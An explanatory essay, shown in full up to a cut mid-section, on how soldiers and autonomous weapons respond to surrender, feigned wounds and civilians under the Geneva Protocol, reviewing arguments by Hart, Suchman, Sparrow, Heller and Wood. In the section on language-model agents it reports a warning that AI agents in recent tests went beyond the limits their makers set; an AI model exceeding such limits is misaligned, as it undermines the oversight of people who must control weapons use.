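# How soldiers and machines handle unforeseen situations on the battlefield

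## What soldiers and machines must decide when a situation was not foreseen

After a commander orders an attack, the people being targeted may move, surrender or be wounded. Soldiers have always had to respond to such changes, and now some weapons must too. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely operated weapon, such as an ordinary armed drone, has no crew aboard, but a person at a distance chooses its targets. Adaptive judgment means recognising that an order or rule no longer fits the situation and acting on its purpose instead. States debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva disagree, among other things, about whether trained soldiers have more of this judgment than machines. A week of talks there among the more than 120 members of the UN's conventional weapons treaty ended in November 2026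 without agreement on how to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Suppose a commander orders a platoon to attack an enemy squad along a tree line at first light and hold the position by noon, so that a supply column can use the road behind it. The commander has marked the field in front of the trees as a kill zone, an area where a unit or weapon has orders to attack whatever enters. Then three things happen that the order did not cover. An enemy soldier stands up and drops his rifle. Another lies still in the grass, and nobody can tell whether he is wounded or pretending. A family trying to escape the fighting walks into the field.

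### The law for each change

The rules come from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol was adopted in 1977, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs publishes its text.

Whether the man who drops his rifle may be attacked depends on Article 41, which forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". A person is hors de combat if his enemy has him in his power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave him unable to defend himself. The protection lasts as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. Dropping a rifle is not on that list. A soldier may drop it because it has jammed, because he needs both hands to crawl, or because he is giving up, and the platoon has to work out which from his hands, his posture and what he does next. Article 41 protects anyone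 whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances" should recognise, as hors de combat, so a careless misreading is no excuse. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, explains that the ban protects a soldier who has laid down his arms until he comes into the enemy's power and becomes a prisoner of war. In front of a tree line, he may have to cross two hundred metres of open ground before that happens.

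Article 41 protects the man in the grass if he is incapacitated. If he is pretending, Article 37 may apply. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. The text's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. The offence depends on both his intent and his actions. He commits perfidy if he plays dead and then shoots the medic who kneels beside him, but not if he plays dead until the platoon has passed and slips away. Camouflage and decoys remain lawful ruses because they do not exploit the enemy's respect for the law. A wounded man and a pretender look the same to the platoon until one of them moves, but Article 41 still protects a wounded man whose comrades have abused that protection.

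Articles 50 and 57 become relevant when the family arrives. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so drawing a kill zone on a map does not change the status of the people who walk into it. Article 57 requires the attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or if they can expect civilian losses that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attackers therefore may not target the family, but they may lawfully continue attacking the squad if the commander judges that the danger to the family is not excessive. That judgment is hard to make from a map, and conditions on the field change while he makes it.

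The protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, but its clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must do so. Someone must be able to notice the family and stop the shooting, and whether anyone can depends on how the attackers have set up the attack.

Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either. Fausto Pocar listed both among the states outside the protocol in a 2001 review of how far it had become custom. Customary law, the practice that states follow because they regard it as binding, still applies to both. The ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross, guardian of the Geneva Conventions) holds in its casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist both in the protocol and as custom. Some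 of these rules are more firmly established as custom than others.

The law is firmest on surrender. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already forbade killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered, killing or wounding by treachery, and declaring that no quarter will be given. The United States is a party to the Hague convention, and the Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that its rules had become custom, so they also bind Israel. An order cannot suspend them. When the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies" in Iran in March 2026, the former Pentagon lawyer Oona Hathaway called such a declaration an unequivocal violation. The retired Army lawyer Daniel Maurer added that subordinates who carried it out could face prosecution, according to Alaska Native News' *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’*. American objections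 to the protocol concern other matters. *Sources Of The Law Of War*, a US Army course text, lists the articles on mercenaries, the natural environment and installations such as dams among those in dispute.

The doubt rule has been more contested. Until 2023 the US Law of War Manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". The Pentagon reversed this in July of that year, as Michael W. Meier, a senior law-of-war adviser to the Army's top lawyer, describes in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and being a man of military age is not enough to overcome the presumption. Meier also holds that no serious commentator reads customary law as requiring the presumption whenever there is any doubt at all. The Department of Defense's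 *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* affirms a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, which is the core of Article 57, and leaves commanders free to act on good-faith assessments "at the speed of relevance". The dispute is now over how much information it takes to displace the presumption. None of this settles what Israel accepts in doubtful cases, for which the Hague rules give no answer.

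### What reaches the soldier and what reaches the weapon

American orders give the reason for a mission as well as the task, and a passage called the commander's intent describes what the mission should achieve, so that a sergeant can still act sensibly when the plan fails. Soldiers also have rules of engagement, their military's instructions on when and against whom they may use force, which can be stricter than the law but not looser. Military lawyers advise commanders on both the law and these rules, a role that Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos* accuses Hegseth of undermining. Soldiers' training includes practice in taking prisoners and the instruction, in the US Army's field manual on land warfare, to treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians.

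The purpose of the attack, the rules and his training together help the sergeant decide how to respond to the dropped rifle. The attack is meant to open the road, and a squad that surrenders opens it as well as a dead one. The rules and his training both require him to stop firing at a man who gives up. Frightened twenty-year-olds with two seconds to decide have a mixed record of applying any of this.

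An autonomous weapon receives a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as a target, along with any limits its user sets on area and time. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) calls the profile "a generalized approximation of a type of target" and notes that the user therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. According to Maya Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, sensors collect data, algorithms compare it with the stored profiles, and the weapon applies force when the two match, with no person evaluating the data first. For human targets, the profile has to consist of stand-ins such as contours or gestures, and it leaves out surroundings such as a road or a supply column.

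Brehm argues against using such profiles on people because detecting a firearm does not show that the person holding it is a lawful target, even with data on clothing, gestures, height and location added. Recognizing that someone is hors de combat is harder still, because it takes a judgment about particular circumstances that sensors do not capture well. Her argument is conceptual and does not rest on tests of any system, and some roboticists dispute that this kind of judgment cannot be programmed. Her point about kill zones holds even if they are right. A military can make an imprecise weapon acceptable by clearing everyone out of the area where it operates. Anyone who turns up there afterwards, like the family in the field, may then have to show that he is not a target, although Article 50 puts the burden on the attacker.

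The longer an autonomous weapon waits to fire after someone activates it, the more the situation may change. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP in November 2026 that a fighter may surrender or be wounded in that interval; Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026) carries the interview in French. The ICRC worries that the weapon may not register the change and respond to it, according to the English version, Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. The interval is seconds for a ship's missile defence but can be years for an antipersonnel mine, which Gisel counts as an old form of autonomous weapon. Whoever laid the mine cannot find out who will step on it.

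### Three kinds of machine

The common description of machines as rule-followers fits some machines much better than others, as the example of the man who drops his rifle shows.

A fixed program follows conditions that an engineer wrote down, such as firing when a radar track has a certain speed, altitude and heading. Warship missile defences work roughly this way, with sailors supervising them but not approving each shot. Gisel considers the danger to civilians limited when these systems are used on the high seas against missiles with a recognisable signature. A gun on land might be programmed to fire at any warm body of human size in its sector. It would fire at a soldier who had dropped his rifle to surrender, and it would be working as designed, because the program doesn't check for a rifle. An engineer could add a condition that holds fire when both arms go up, but the gun would still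 shoot a surrendering man who couldn't raise a broken arm, and it would spare a man who raised both hands to throw a grenade. The advantage of such a program is that its builders can read the conditions beforehand and work out most of what it will do.

Developers train an image recogniser on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting the software until its labels match theirs, instead of writing the conditions for each label. Given a new picture, it outputs a label and usually a confidence score. The war in Ukraine has produced semi-autonomous drones with "last-mile capability", in which, as Qubit reports, artificial intelligence takes control for the final approach. Suppose such a drone's software has labelled the man in our example "soldier" with 94 per cent confidence. When he drops his rifle, a few dozen pixels change and the label stays the same. The label is still correct, but the system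 has none for a soldier whom the law now protects. Its developers could add one and train the system on pictures of raised hands and white cloth, but its performance would then depend on how closely this man, in this light, resembles those pictures. A person may have selected him as a target while he was still armed, but nobody can respond to the dropped rifle unless the drone's design lets that person break off the final approach.

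A language-model agent is a general-purpose language model, software trained on vast amounts of text, that plans and takes actions through software tools. Unlike with the other two, an officer can tell it the reason for the attack. Its instructions can describe the order, the supply column and the rules of engagement in ordinary sentences, and include the whole of Article 41. If it then receives a report that an enemy has thrown down his rifle and is standing with open hands, it may well conclude correctly that the man is surrendering and the firing should stop. But if a camera system has reported him as "armed male, moving", the agent will be reasoning from a wrong description. Even an agent that states the law correctly may still act against it. Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* quotes Gisel on the danger of such actions, asking people to imagine the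 risk if AI agents, which in recent tests had gone outside the limits their makers set, became part of a weapon system.

### Failures that give no warning

Weapons designers cannot list every situation in advance. The concern that autonomous systems will meet situations they were not designed for recurs throughout *Estamos cerca de que las máquinas maten sin control humano*, the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's account of a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president in August 2026.

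Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a recogniser trained on pictures of standing men in summer daylight is under distribution shift when it flies over snow at dusk. A single input is out of distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data, such as a casualty wrapped in a foil blanket when no training picture showed one. The system may still be right in either case, but its errors are dangerous when it fails silently, giving a wrong output without warning, such as a wrong label with high confidence. Recognisers are prone to silent failure because their training forces them to pick among the labels they have.

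Calibration and abstention can help guard against silent failure. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives at 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. An operator can then treat a low score as a reason to look again, but a system that is well calibrated on a test range may not be over the snow. A system abstains when it declines to decide, usually so that it can hand the case to a person. That helps with the man in the grass, where waiting may do little harm, but hardly at all with an incoming missile, which leaves little time for a person to decide.

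Soldiers, like machines, can be wrong without giving any warning. A rifleman may be sure that a man in the grass is reaching for a grenade and be mistaken, and whole staffs can make the same kind of mistake with accurate weapons. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 civilians, according to an article in Homeland Security News Wire. The article attributes the strike to the United States and cites reporting that outdated intelligence had misidentified the building. Maps clearly marked it as a school, but this information, which should have stopped the attack, did not reach the decision.

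This raises two questions, and the answers may differ. The first is whether trained soldiers adapt better than weapons that run on written conditions, learned labels or language models when a rifle drops, a man lies still or a family walks into the field. The second is whose failures someone can see in time to stop them. If a soldier misreads a surrender, a comrade beside him may shout. A recogniser that makes fewer mistakes could still be the worse risk if it gives each mistake a high score and nobody is watching, because Article 57's requirement to stop an attack when the error "becomes apparent" depends on someone noticing the error.

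## Arguments over whether battlefield judgment can be programmed or learned

Much of the debate over weapons and unforeseen situations comes from philosophers and lawyers who reason about what rules, programs and surrender are, without testing any weapon. One of their starting points, *The Concept of Law* (1961), is not about war. In it, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an open texture, meaning that their words settle ordinary cases and leave others undecided. A rule banning vehicles from a park, for example, plainly covers a car, but its wording alone does not settle whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart reasoned that lawmakers cannot know every combination of facts that will arise, and so have not decided what they would want in the cases they failed to imagine. He argued that officials could apply rules mechanically only in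 a world with a finite number of features, all known beforehand.

Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". That wording covers a man who throws his rifle away, raises both hands and walks forward, but it doesn't settle the case of a man who drops his rifle and lies face down, or of a squad in which one soldier waves a shirt while another keeps shooting. The argument against programming is that a program applies conditions fixed beforehand, and some surrenders will fall outside any such conditions. Sooner or later, the program will therefore give an answer that defeats the rule's purpose. It has no way to consult that purpose, whereas a soldier can remember that the rule exists to spare people who have stopped fighting.

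The best reply begins with Hart himself, who thought that most cases were plain and criticised those who concluded from the hard ones that rules decide nothing. The word "clearly" also excludes many doubtful gestures from the rule's protection, so a program that looks only for unmistakable signs might follow the law most of the time. An engineer can also program the machine to hold fire and call a person when in doubt. Open texture would then lead to some missed attacks but no deaths. This works only if the machine detects that a case is doubtful, and in a silent failure it does not. Hart's argument establishes that borderline cases will exist, but not how common they are in combat or how well a frightened rifleman decides them, since the borderline cases he had in mind go to judges, who have time to hear both sides.

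### Conditions that nobody can list

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took a related argument to the UN talks in Geneva. She argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) that a military order never contains everything a soldier needs to carry it out, because nobody knows the exact conditions of combat beforehand. Soldiers supply the rest through situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around them. The designers of a self-directing machine, by contrast, must specify unambiguously the conditions under which it should act, and nobody can specify situational awareness that way. Since the law of war assumes such awareness, she doubts that a weapon could lawfully choose human targets by itself.

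Her main example is the civilian, whom the first Additional Protocol defines negatively, as a person who is not a combatant. She holds that no programmer can turn this definition into a recognition algorithm. An infrared sensor may detect a person but cannot establish that the person has no military role. She adds that combat differs from the settings where automation has succeeded because the opponent works hard to defeat any assumption about his behavior.

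Suchman's argument is strong against a fixed program. A gun that fires at every warm body in its sector fails in the way she describes. But the argument as stated depends on someone having to write down the conditions for "soldier" or "civilian", which developers of a learned recogniser never do. Suchman responded to this difficulty in a footnote, writing that learning algorithms still rely on data in specified formats and lack "open-ended horizons of input".

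That answer is true of a drone's recogniser. Its developers chose the camera, the labels and the training pictures, and a system without a microphone cannot register a man shouting that he surrenders. But it is a much weaker point than the original argument, because having to choose the kind of data in advance is a milder limit than having to list the conditions in advance, and people also work with a fixed set of senses. A learned system may pick up from examples a distinction that nobody can put into words. The answer is weaker still against a language-model agent, which can take in almost any situation that someone can describe or photograph, along with the purpose of the order. Suchman's statement that no research result pointed the other way dates from 2016, before such agents existed. An agent still depends on the description it receives, as with the camera report of an "armed male,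 moving".

Another argument in Suchman's paper holds up better when applied to machines that learn. She takes it from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. In this argument, a program is correct if it does what its specification requires, and reliable if the specification also suits the conditions the program meets. Simulated tests can show that a weapon is correct, but they can never guarantee that it is reliable. That takes repeated trials under conditions close to real use, or experience of real use, and Suchman considers both impossible for complex weapons with deadly effects. The gap between correctness and reliability resembles distribution shift. Suchman goes too far in ruling out experience of real use, since a war does provide it, though people facing the weapon are harmed while that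 experience accumulates.

Suchman worries that a machine will do only what someone wrote down, but machine learning raises the opposite worry, that software will act in ways nobody specified. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president share this second worry. Their 2023 joint appeal, published by the United Nations as *UN Secretary-General, President of International Committee of Red Cross Jointly Call*, describes machine learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description is loose, because developers can train a recogniser and then freeze it so that it no longer changes in the field. But the user of a frozen recogniser still cannot tell beforehand how it will respond to a foil blanket or a broken arm. A designer who avoids Suchman's objection by letting the weapon learn therefore gives up the conditions that people can read in a fixed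 program.

### Why surrender is hard to recognise

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, is the fullest treatment of surrender. Sparrow assumes that in some settings machines will accurately distinguish military from civilian objects. He sketches how one might find enemy infantry by treating as a soldier every body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who drops his rifle at his feet would still meet that condition. To spare him, the machine would have to recognise that he is surrendering as well as that he is a soldier.

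Sparrow argues that recognising surrender takes more than matching gestures, because the signs vary between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides may not share the same conventions. The attacker has to recognise three intentions. The surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, intends the enemy to notice this, and intends his signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent. The last intention matters because surrender works somewhat like a promise, where sincerely giving the sign changes the person's status. Sparrow says people have an evolved talent for reading intentions from behaviour, and he expected machines to struggle with surrender for perhaps several decades. He accepts that a sophisticated enough machine could in theory do whatever people can.

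Perfidy makes the task harder. If a weapon stops attacking whenever enemy soldiers raise their hands, they will learn to do so when it arrives and pick up their rifles when it leaves. A machine might well detect the trick if a squad opened fire straight away, but if the same squad raised its hands again the next day, the machine would have to judge whether the men were faking again or really surrendering. Machines also cannot take prisoners. Troops who surrendered to one with no enemy soldiers nearby would lose nothing by it, and Sparrow thinks they could rightly take up arms again after a reasonable time if nobody came for them. Armies that knew this might come to distrust every surrender to a machine.

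Sparrow argues that using machines where people may surrender is morally suspect, because nobody may attack people who clearly signal surrender, and machines cannot yet reliably read intentions in context, as recognizing surrender requires. The argument depends on how reliable a machine must be, and he offers three standards. The lowest is how well soldiers actually do, including careless ones. A stricter one is what anyone may reasonably expect of a soldier, that he make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has given up. The strictest is near perfection, on the ground that a machine's performance has no obvious upper limit. Sparrow doesn't choose among them, but he says that people who justify the laws of war by their results should accept the first, since a machine that matched soldiers would cause no extra deaths, while people who think each surrendered soldier has a claim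 on his attacker should ask for at least the second.

He also considers ways around the problem. A weapon could ask a person for permission, but it would have to ask before every attack, because one that asked only when in doubt would attack without asking if it was wrongly sure that a man was still fighting. Asking every time would sacrifice speed and the ability to work without a radio link, the two things armies most want from autonomy. A weapon could fire only at units that are firing, but the enemy would then stop shooting whenever it came near, which is lawful. Armies could arm it to destroy rifles or guns and spare people, but almost any force that disables a weapon may kill its crew. Electronic surrender beacons, agreed in advance, would leave out militias and anyone who had lost his device.

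Sparrow sees the most hope in limiting autonomous weapons to settings where the signs of surrender are few and standard. Tank crews who surrender usually turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and its crew comes on deck under a white flag. Machines could plausibly learn to recognise these signs. This approach does not help with infantry in towns or jungle, where Sparrow finds surrender hardest to recognise, and helps little with a squad in a tree line.

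### Weapons on a tight leash and on a long one

If no workaround succeeds, an army may still want to use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender, and Sparrow describes two situations in which it might. In the first, the weapon is on a tight leash, meaning that it reaches its target soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that the person launching it is already watching. Sparrow compares this to firing a torpedo. An American Mk 48 fired at its maximum range may run for about forty minutes, during which the enemy ship could signal surrender. If the torpedo then sank the ship, Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy and not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked for signs of surrender while that was possible. He would see no separate moral problem in the torpedo's inability to recognise a lowered flag.

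A weapon under loose human control may search for a long time and choose targets that nobody had in mind when it was launched. Sparrow gives the example of an undersea vehicle sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. The person who launches it has little idea whether any particular ship has surrendered or is about to.

One defence of launching a weapon that may miss signs of surrender is that the user can first estimate how often it will meet targets that have surrendered and how often it will miss the signs, and launch only if the resulting risk is low enough. Suppose a weapon encounters 200 soldiers, 10 of whom have surrendered, and misses the signs half the time. It would attack 5 soldiers whom the law protects. A commander could reduce that number by shortening the search or by using a weapon that recognises surrender more reliably.

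Sparrow raises two objections to leaving the matter there. The duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular man whose life is at stake, and in his case no person has checked whether he has surrendered and the machine cannot reliably tell. Launching a weapon that the user knows will miss some surrenders also comes close to ordering no quarter, even if the user wishes it were better at recognising them. Whether it comes too close depends on whether the ban on such orders only forbids armies to deny the chance of surrender deliberately or also obliges them to keep that chance open. Critics can compare long-leash weapons to antipersonnel mines, which most states have banned, and defenders can answer that the law permits anti-tank mines, which cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow is undecided, but notes that if launching such a weapon counts as attacking everything that fits its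 target profile, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of targets that fit, however good the sensors are.

Distinguishing between weapons on a tight leash and weapons on a long one is useful because it shifts the question from whether machines have judgment to how much judgment the user has handed over. The person who fires a weapon on a tight leash has already dealt with most of what could go wrong. With a long leash, the dropped rifle, the man in the grass and the family all appear after anyone last looked.

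### Outward signs and tired soldiers

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, rejects the ideas that recognising surrender requires mind-reading and that human soldiers do it competently. He argues that Article 41 depends on what a combatant does, not what he thinks. A combatant who wants to surrender but gives no sign of it remains a lawful target, while one who raises his hands is protected until he does something hostile, even if the enemy suspects a trick. Recognising surrender therefore means recognising a limited number of behaviours, such as raised hands, a white flag or, for an aircraft, waggling wings, and Heller sees no reason why machines could never do this.

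He observes that perfidy has survived for centuries because it works on people. A soldier who suspects a feigned surrender can judge only by the other man's movements, such as a hand reaching for a rifle, and a machine could register the same movements. It could also wait longer, because it has no instinct of self-preservation.

Heller's best point about unforeseen cases is that a machine can wait. A rifleman who waits to see whether a man lying in the grass is really wounded risks his own life, while a drone risks only itself. The advantage shrinks when the machine is guarding soldiers, because the delay then endangers them. Sparrow reads the law as sometimes allowing soldiers to attack people who signal surrender, when they can reasonably conclude that it is a trick. Heller thinks soldiers must hold fire until a hostile act. If he is right, a machine doesn't need to tell real intentions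 from feigned ones, and the program becomes much simpler.

Heller's list of behaviours is less certain than he suggests. The ICRC commentary he quotes introduces the raised hands with "In general" and goes on to "another way", which reads like a set of examples rather than a complete list. This returns the argument to Hart and to the man who cannot raise a broken arm. Heller's evidence on recognition is also only loosely related to the battlefield. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy and a security product that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure concerns surrender or shows how the system behaves when it is wrong.

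In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, described a case in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. It argued that a person would understand the scene, while a machine might register two armed individuals and someone running towards it. Heller thinks a machine could do well if the guns looked like toys or if the mother shouted a clear word such as "play". If the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear, he concedes that a person would be better able to understand her fear and the children's game.

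Heller then imagines a more realistic soldier, a terrified new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours, has recently seen a friend die, and meets fifteen-year-old boys in the middle of a battle. This soldier may well shoot. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised human who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. He cites psychological research, including experiments on decisions to shoot, to support his claim that no such person exists, and he thinks machines should be compared with real soldiers instead.

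This is a good objection to anyone who moves from "people can read intentions" to "soldiers in combat do", but it does not show that machines would do better. Heller subjects his recruit to noise, heat and fear, while his machine picks up the mother's words clearly and translates them. A comparison equally hard on both would give the machine smoke, a muddy lens and a dialect missing from its training data. His conclusion that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do is a forecast, and his detailed evidence is mostly about the weaknesses of people.

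### What the attacker could have known

The philosopher Nathan Wood also disputes the critics' legal argument. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he argues that they focus on weapons, while the law mostly governs attacks. Every weapon has limits, and a commander who knows them must decide whether the weapon suits the place and purpose. A limited weapon can therefore be unlawful in one operation and lawful in another. Wood responds similarly to the charge of unpredictability. He argues that a system must be "predictable enough for a particular mission", and that commanders can make it more predictable by narrowing its target profile, area or ammunition.

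Wood agrees with Heller that a person surrendering has to make that clear. For the wounded, he relies on the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 and on a principle from the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals after the Second World War, that a court should judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time. A soldier clearing a trench can hear a man scream and has to take that into account, but the law doesn't require this of the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench, who cannot hear him. The legal standard for an autonomous weapon would likewise depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

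One worry is that an army could reduce its duties by sending a weapon that senses less. Wood answers that the rules on precautions and proportionality also apply to the choice of weapon. But the passages he quotes from those rules concern harm to civilians. Under them, harm to the family in the field would count, but it is much less clear how much harm to the wounded soldier in the grass would.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A commander can drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the building or send a small armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander should send the drone, even though it will wrongly select some civilians as targets,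 because he would direct either weapon at the same military objective and the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians.

This argument is persuasive if the choice is between those two weapons. It helps less with situations nobody foresaw, because the example assumes a known error rate, which would not be available in such situations. Wood expects the drone to identify the soldiers in the building by their combat dress and kill them all, and he gives it no way to respond if one throws down his weapon. The bomb could not respond either. Soldiers entering the building might, but Wood does not include them among the options.

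His examples of predictable weapons, which include missiles that home in on radar signals, have a similar gap. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, quoted by Head Topics, worries about loitering munitions, which search for an enemy radar and dive onto it, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. In that case, the weapon would identify its target correctly but fail to detect the civilian use that ought to have stopped the attack.

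### Out of the fight, depending on who is attacking

An earlier paper by Wood and Steven Umbrello of the University of Turin, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, does not fit easily with the view that recognising protected people is mostly a matter of recognising objects. It starts from the part of Article 41 that protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". Umbrello and Wood imagine a tank brigade in the desert in 1991 that comes across a platoon of Iraqi infantry. The platoon has rifles but no radios, and nobody else nearby to shoot at. The Iraqis are healthy and have not surrendered, but they cannot harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood think that they are arguably out of the fight, and that the tank crews may drive on, disarm them or take them prisoner, but may not simply kill them.

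If foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the Iraqis are even more outgunned than before, but they can kill some of the men on foot, so they are back in the fight even though nothing about them has changed. The same reasoning applies to an armed drone flying over an isolated enemy company. The company may be out of the fight in relation to the drone if the drone is on its way to another target, but not if it is protecting a ground team that has to pass the company. Whether someone is hors de combat would then depend on what each side can do to the other, and a weapon would need different criteria for different missions, sometimes for different days of the same mission. For example, an army taking a city may treat armed enemies as fighters, but once it holds the city, many of the same people are in its power.

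Most armies would reject the desert example, as Umbrello and Wood half expect. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about when someone is in the enemy's power. They also admit they have no direct answer to the objection that an army may lawfully bomb a train carrying defenceless tank crews far from the front. If their reading is too generous, fewer people are protected without making a gesture, but some still are, such as soldiers who are unconscious or too badly hurt to lift a rifle.

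The practical conclusion is better supported than the examples. Umbrello and Wood argue that no single set of criteria for hors de combat can serve every autonomous weapon, and that weapons able to work out the shifting criteria for themselves were not technically possible when they wrote. They conclude that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules while it is in use. This leaves adaptive judgment to a person, but it requires a working link to the weapon and someone who knows that the situation has changed. A weapon built to operate out of contact may have neither.

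### The same disagreement among governments

The ICRC's proposals largely reflect this debate. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants legal limits on targets, duration, area and scale of force, with a person able to intervene. Maurer, then the ICRC's president, asked in his 2021 speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* how weapons would spare injured soldiers with nobody there to recognise them. The ICRC told the Geneva talks that year that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision, but that military interest was moving towards longer missions in cities.

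The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia oppose a new treaty and argue that existing law is enough, a position close to Wood's. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not define the appropriate level, so a commander could comply by judging carefully before the launch and not at all afterwards. The treaty talks require consensus, and the November 2026 round closed without an immediate mandate to negotiate, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026). A month earlier, 163 countries had backed a call for action in a General Assembly committee. The ICRC called the outcome of the talks a missed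 opportunity but took some comfort that most states wanted negotiations to begin.

These writers disagree partly on moral grounds, which no test will settle. If a weapon attacked fewer surrendering men than soldiers do, Heller would consider the question resolved, but someone who accepts Sparrow's point about the duty to each particular man would not. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts that none of them measured. Sparrow's calculation requires the share of surrenders that a given weapon misses, and Heller's comparison requires the same figure for soldiers under the same conditions. How much Hart's doubtful cases matter depends on whether they make up a fifth of surrenders or one in a thousand. Even careful measurement may not be enough for the case of the man lying in the grass, since Heller himself sees no obvious way to compare how well people and machines recognise perfidy.

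## Experiments and surveys on how soldiers decide whether to shoot

Psychologists study cadets on exercises, soldiers and police officers in staged shootings, and answers to questionnaires, because nobody can count during a battle how often soldiers misjudge people who have stopped fighting. Research into how experienced people make quick decisions helps explain the results.

### How experienced people recognise a situation

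In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list their options and compare them. A commander usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected him to weigh two. He had learned patterns from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, and when he recognised a fire as a familiar kind, a plausible action came to mind. He then imagined carrying it out in that building. If it would work, he gave the order. If he saw a flaw, he adjusted the action, and he turned to the next most plausible one only if he couldn't fix the first.

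Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) presented it alongside other models of how people decide outside the laboratory, and later studies found the same process in military command.

The sergeant facing the tree line might go through similar steps. He sees a rifle fall, recognises a surrender, and thinks of calling the man forward. He imagines this and realises that the man would have to cross ground where the rest of the enemy squad is still shooting, so he signals him to lie down and stay where he is. Nothing in the order told him to do this. He used adaptive judgment when he noticed that the scene no longer matched what the order had led him to expect and changed his plan before acting. Klein's model explains how someone could do this in a few seconds.

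The model explains good decisions but doesn't estimate how common they are. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion and their history of success, because most of the jobs they study have no score like a chess rating. Studies that begin with people known for deciding well cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary riflemen decide badly.

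### Which of these judgments soldiers can learn

Daniel Kahneman, Klein's co-author, had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and the two expected to disagree. They came to agree that a fast judgment deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions, as do nurses who can tell that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it. Stock pickers do not, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

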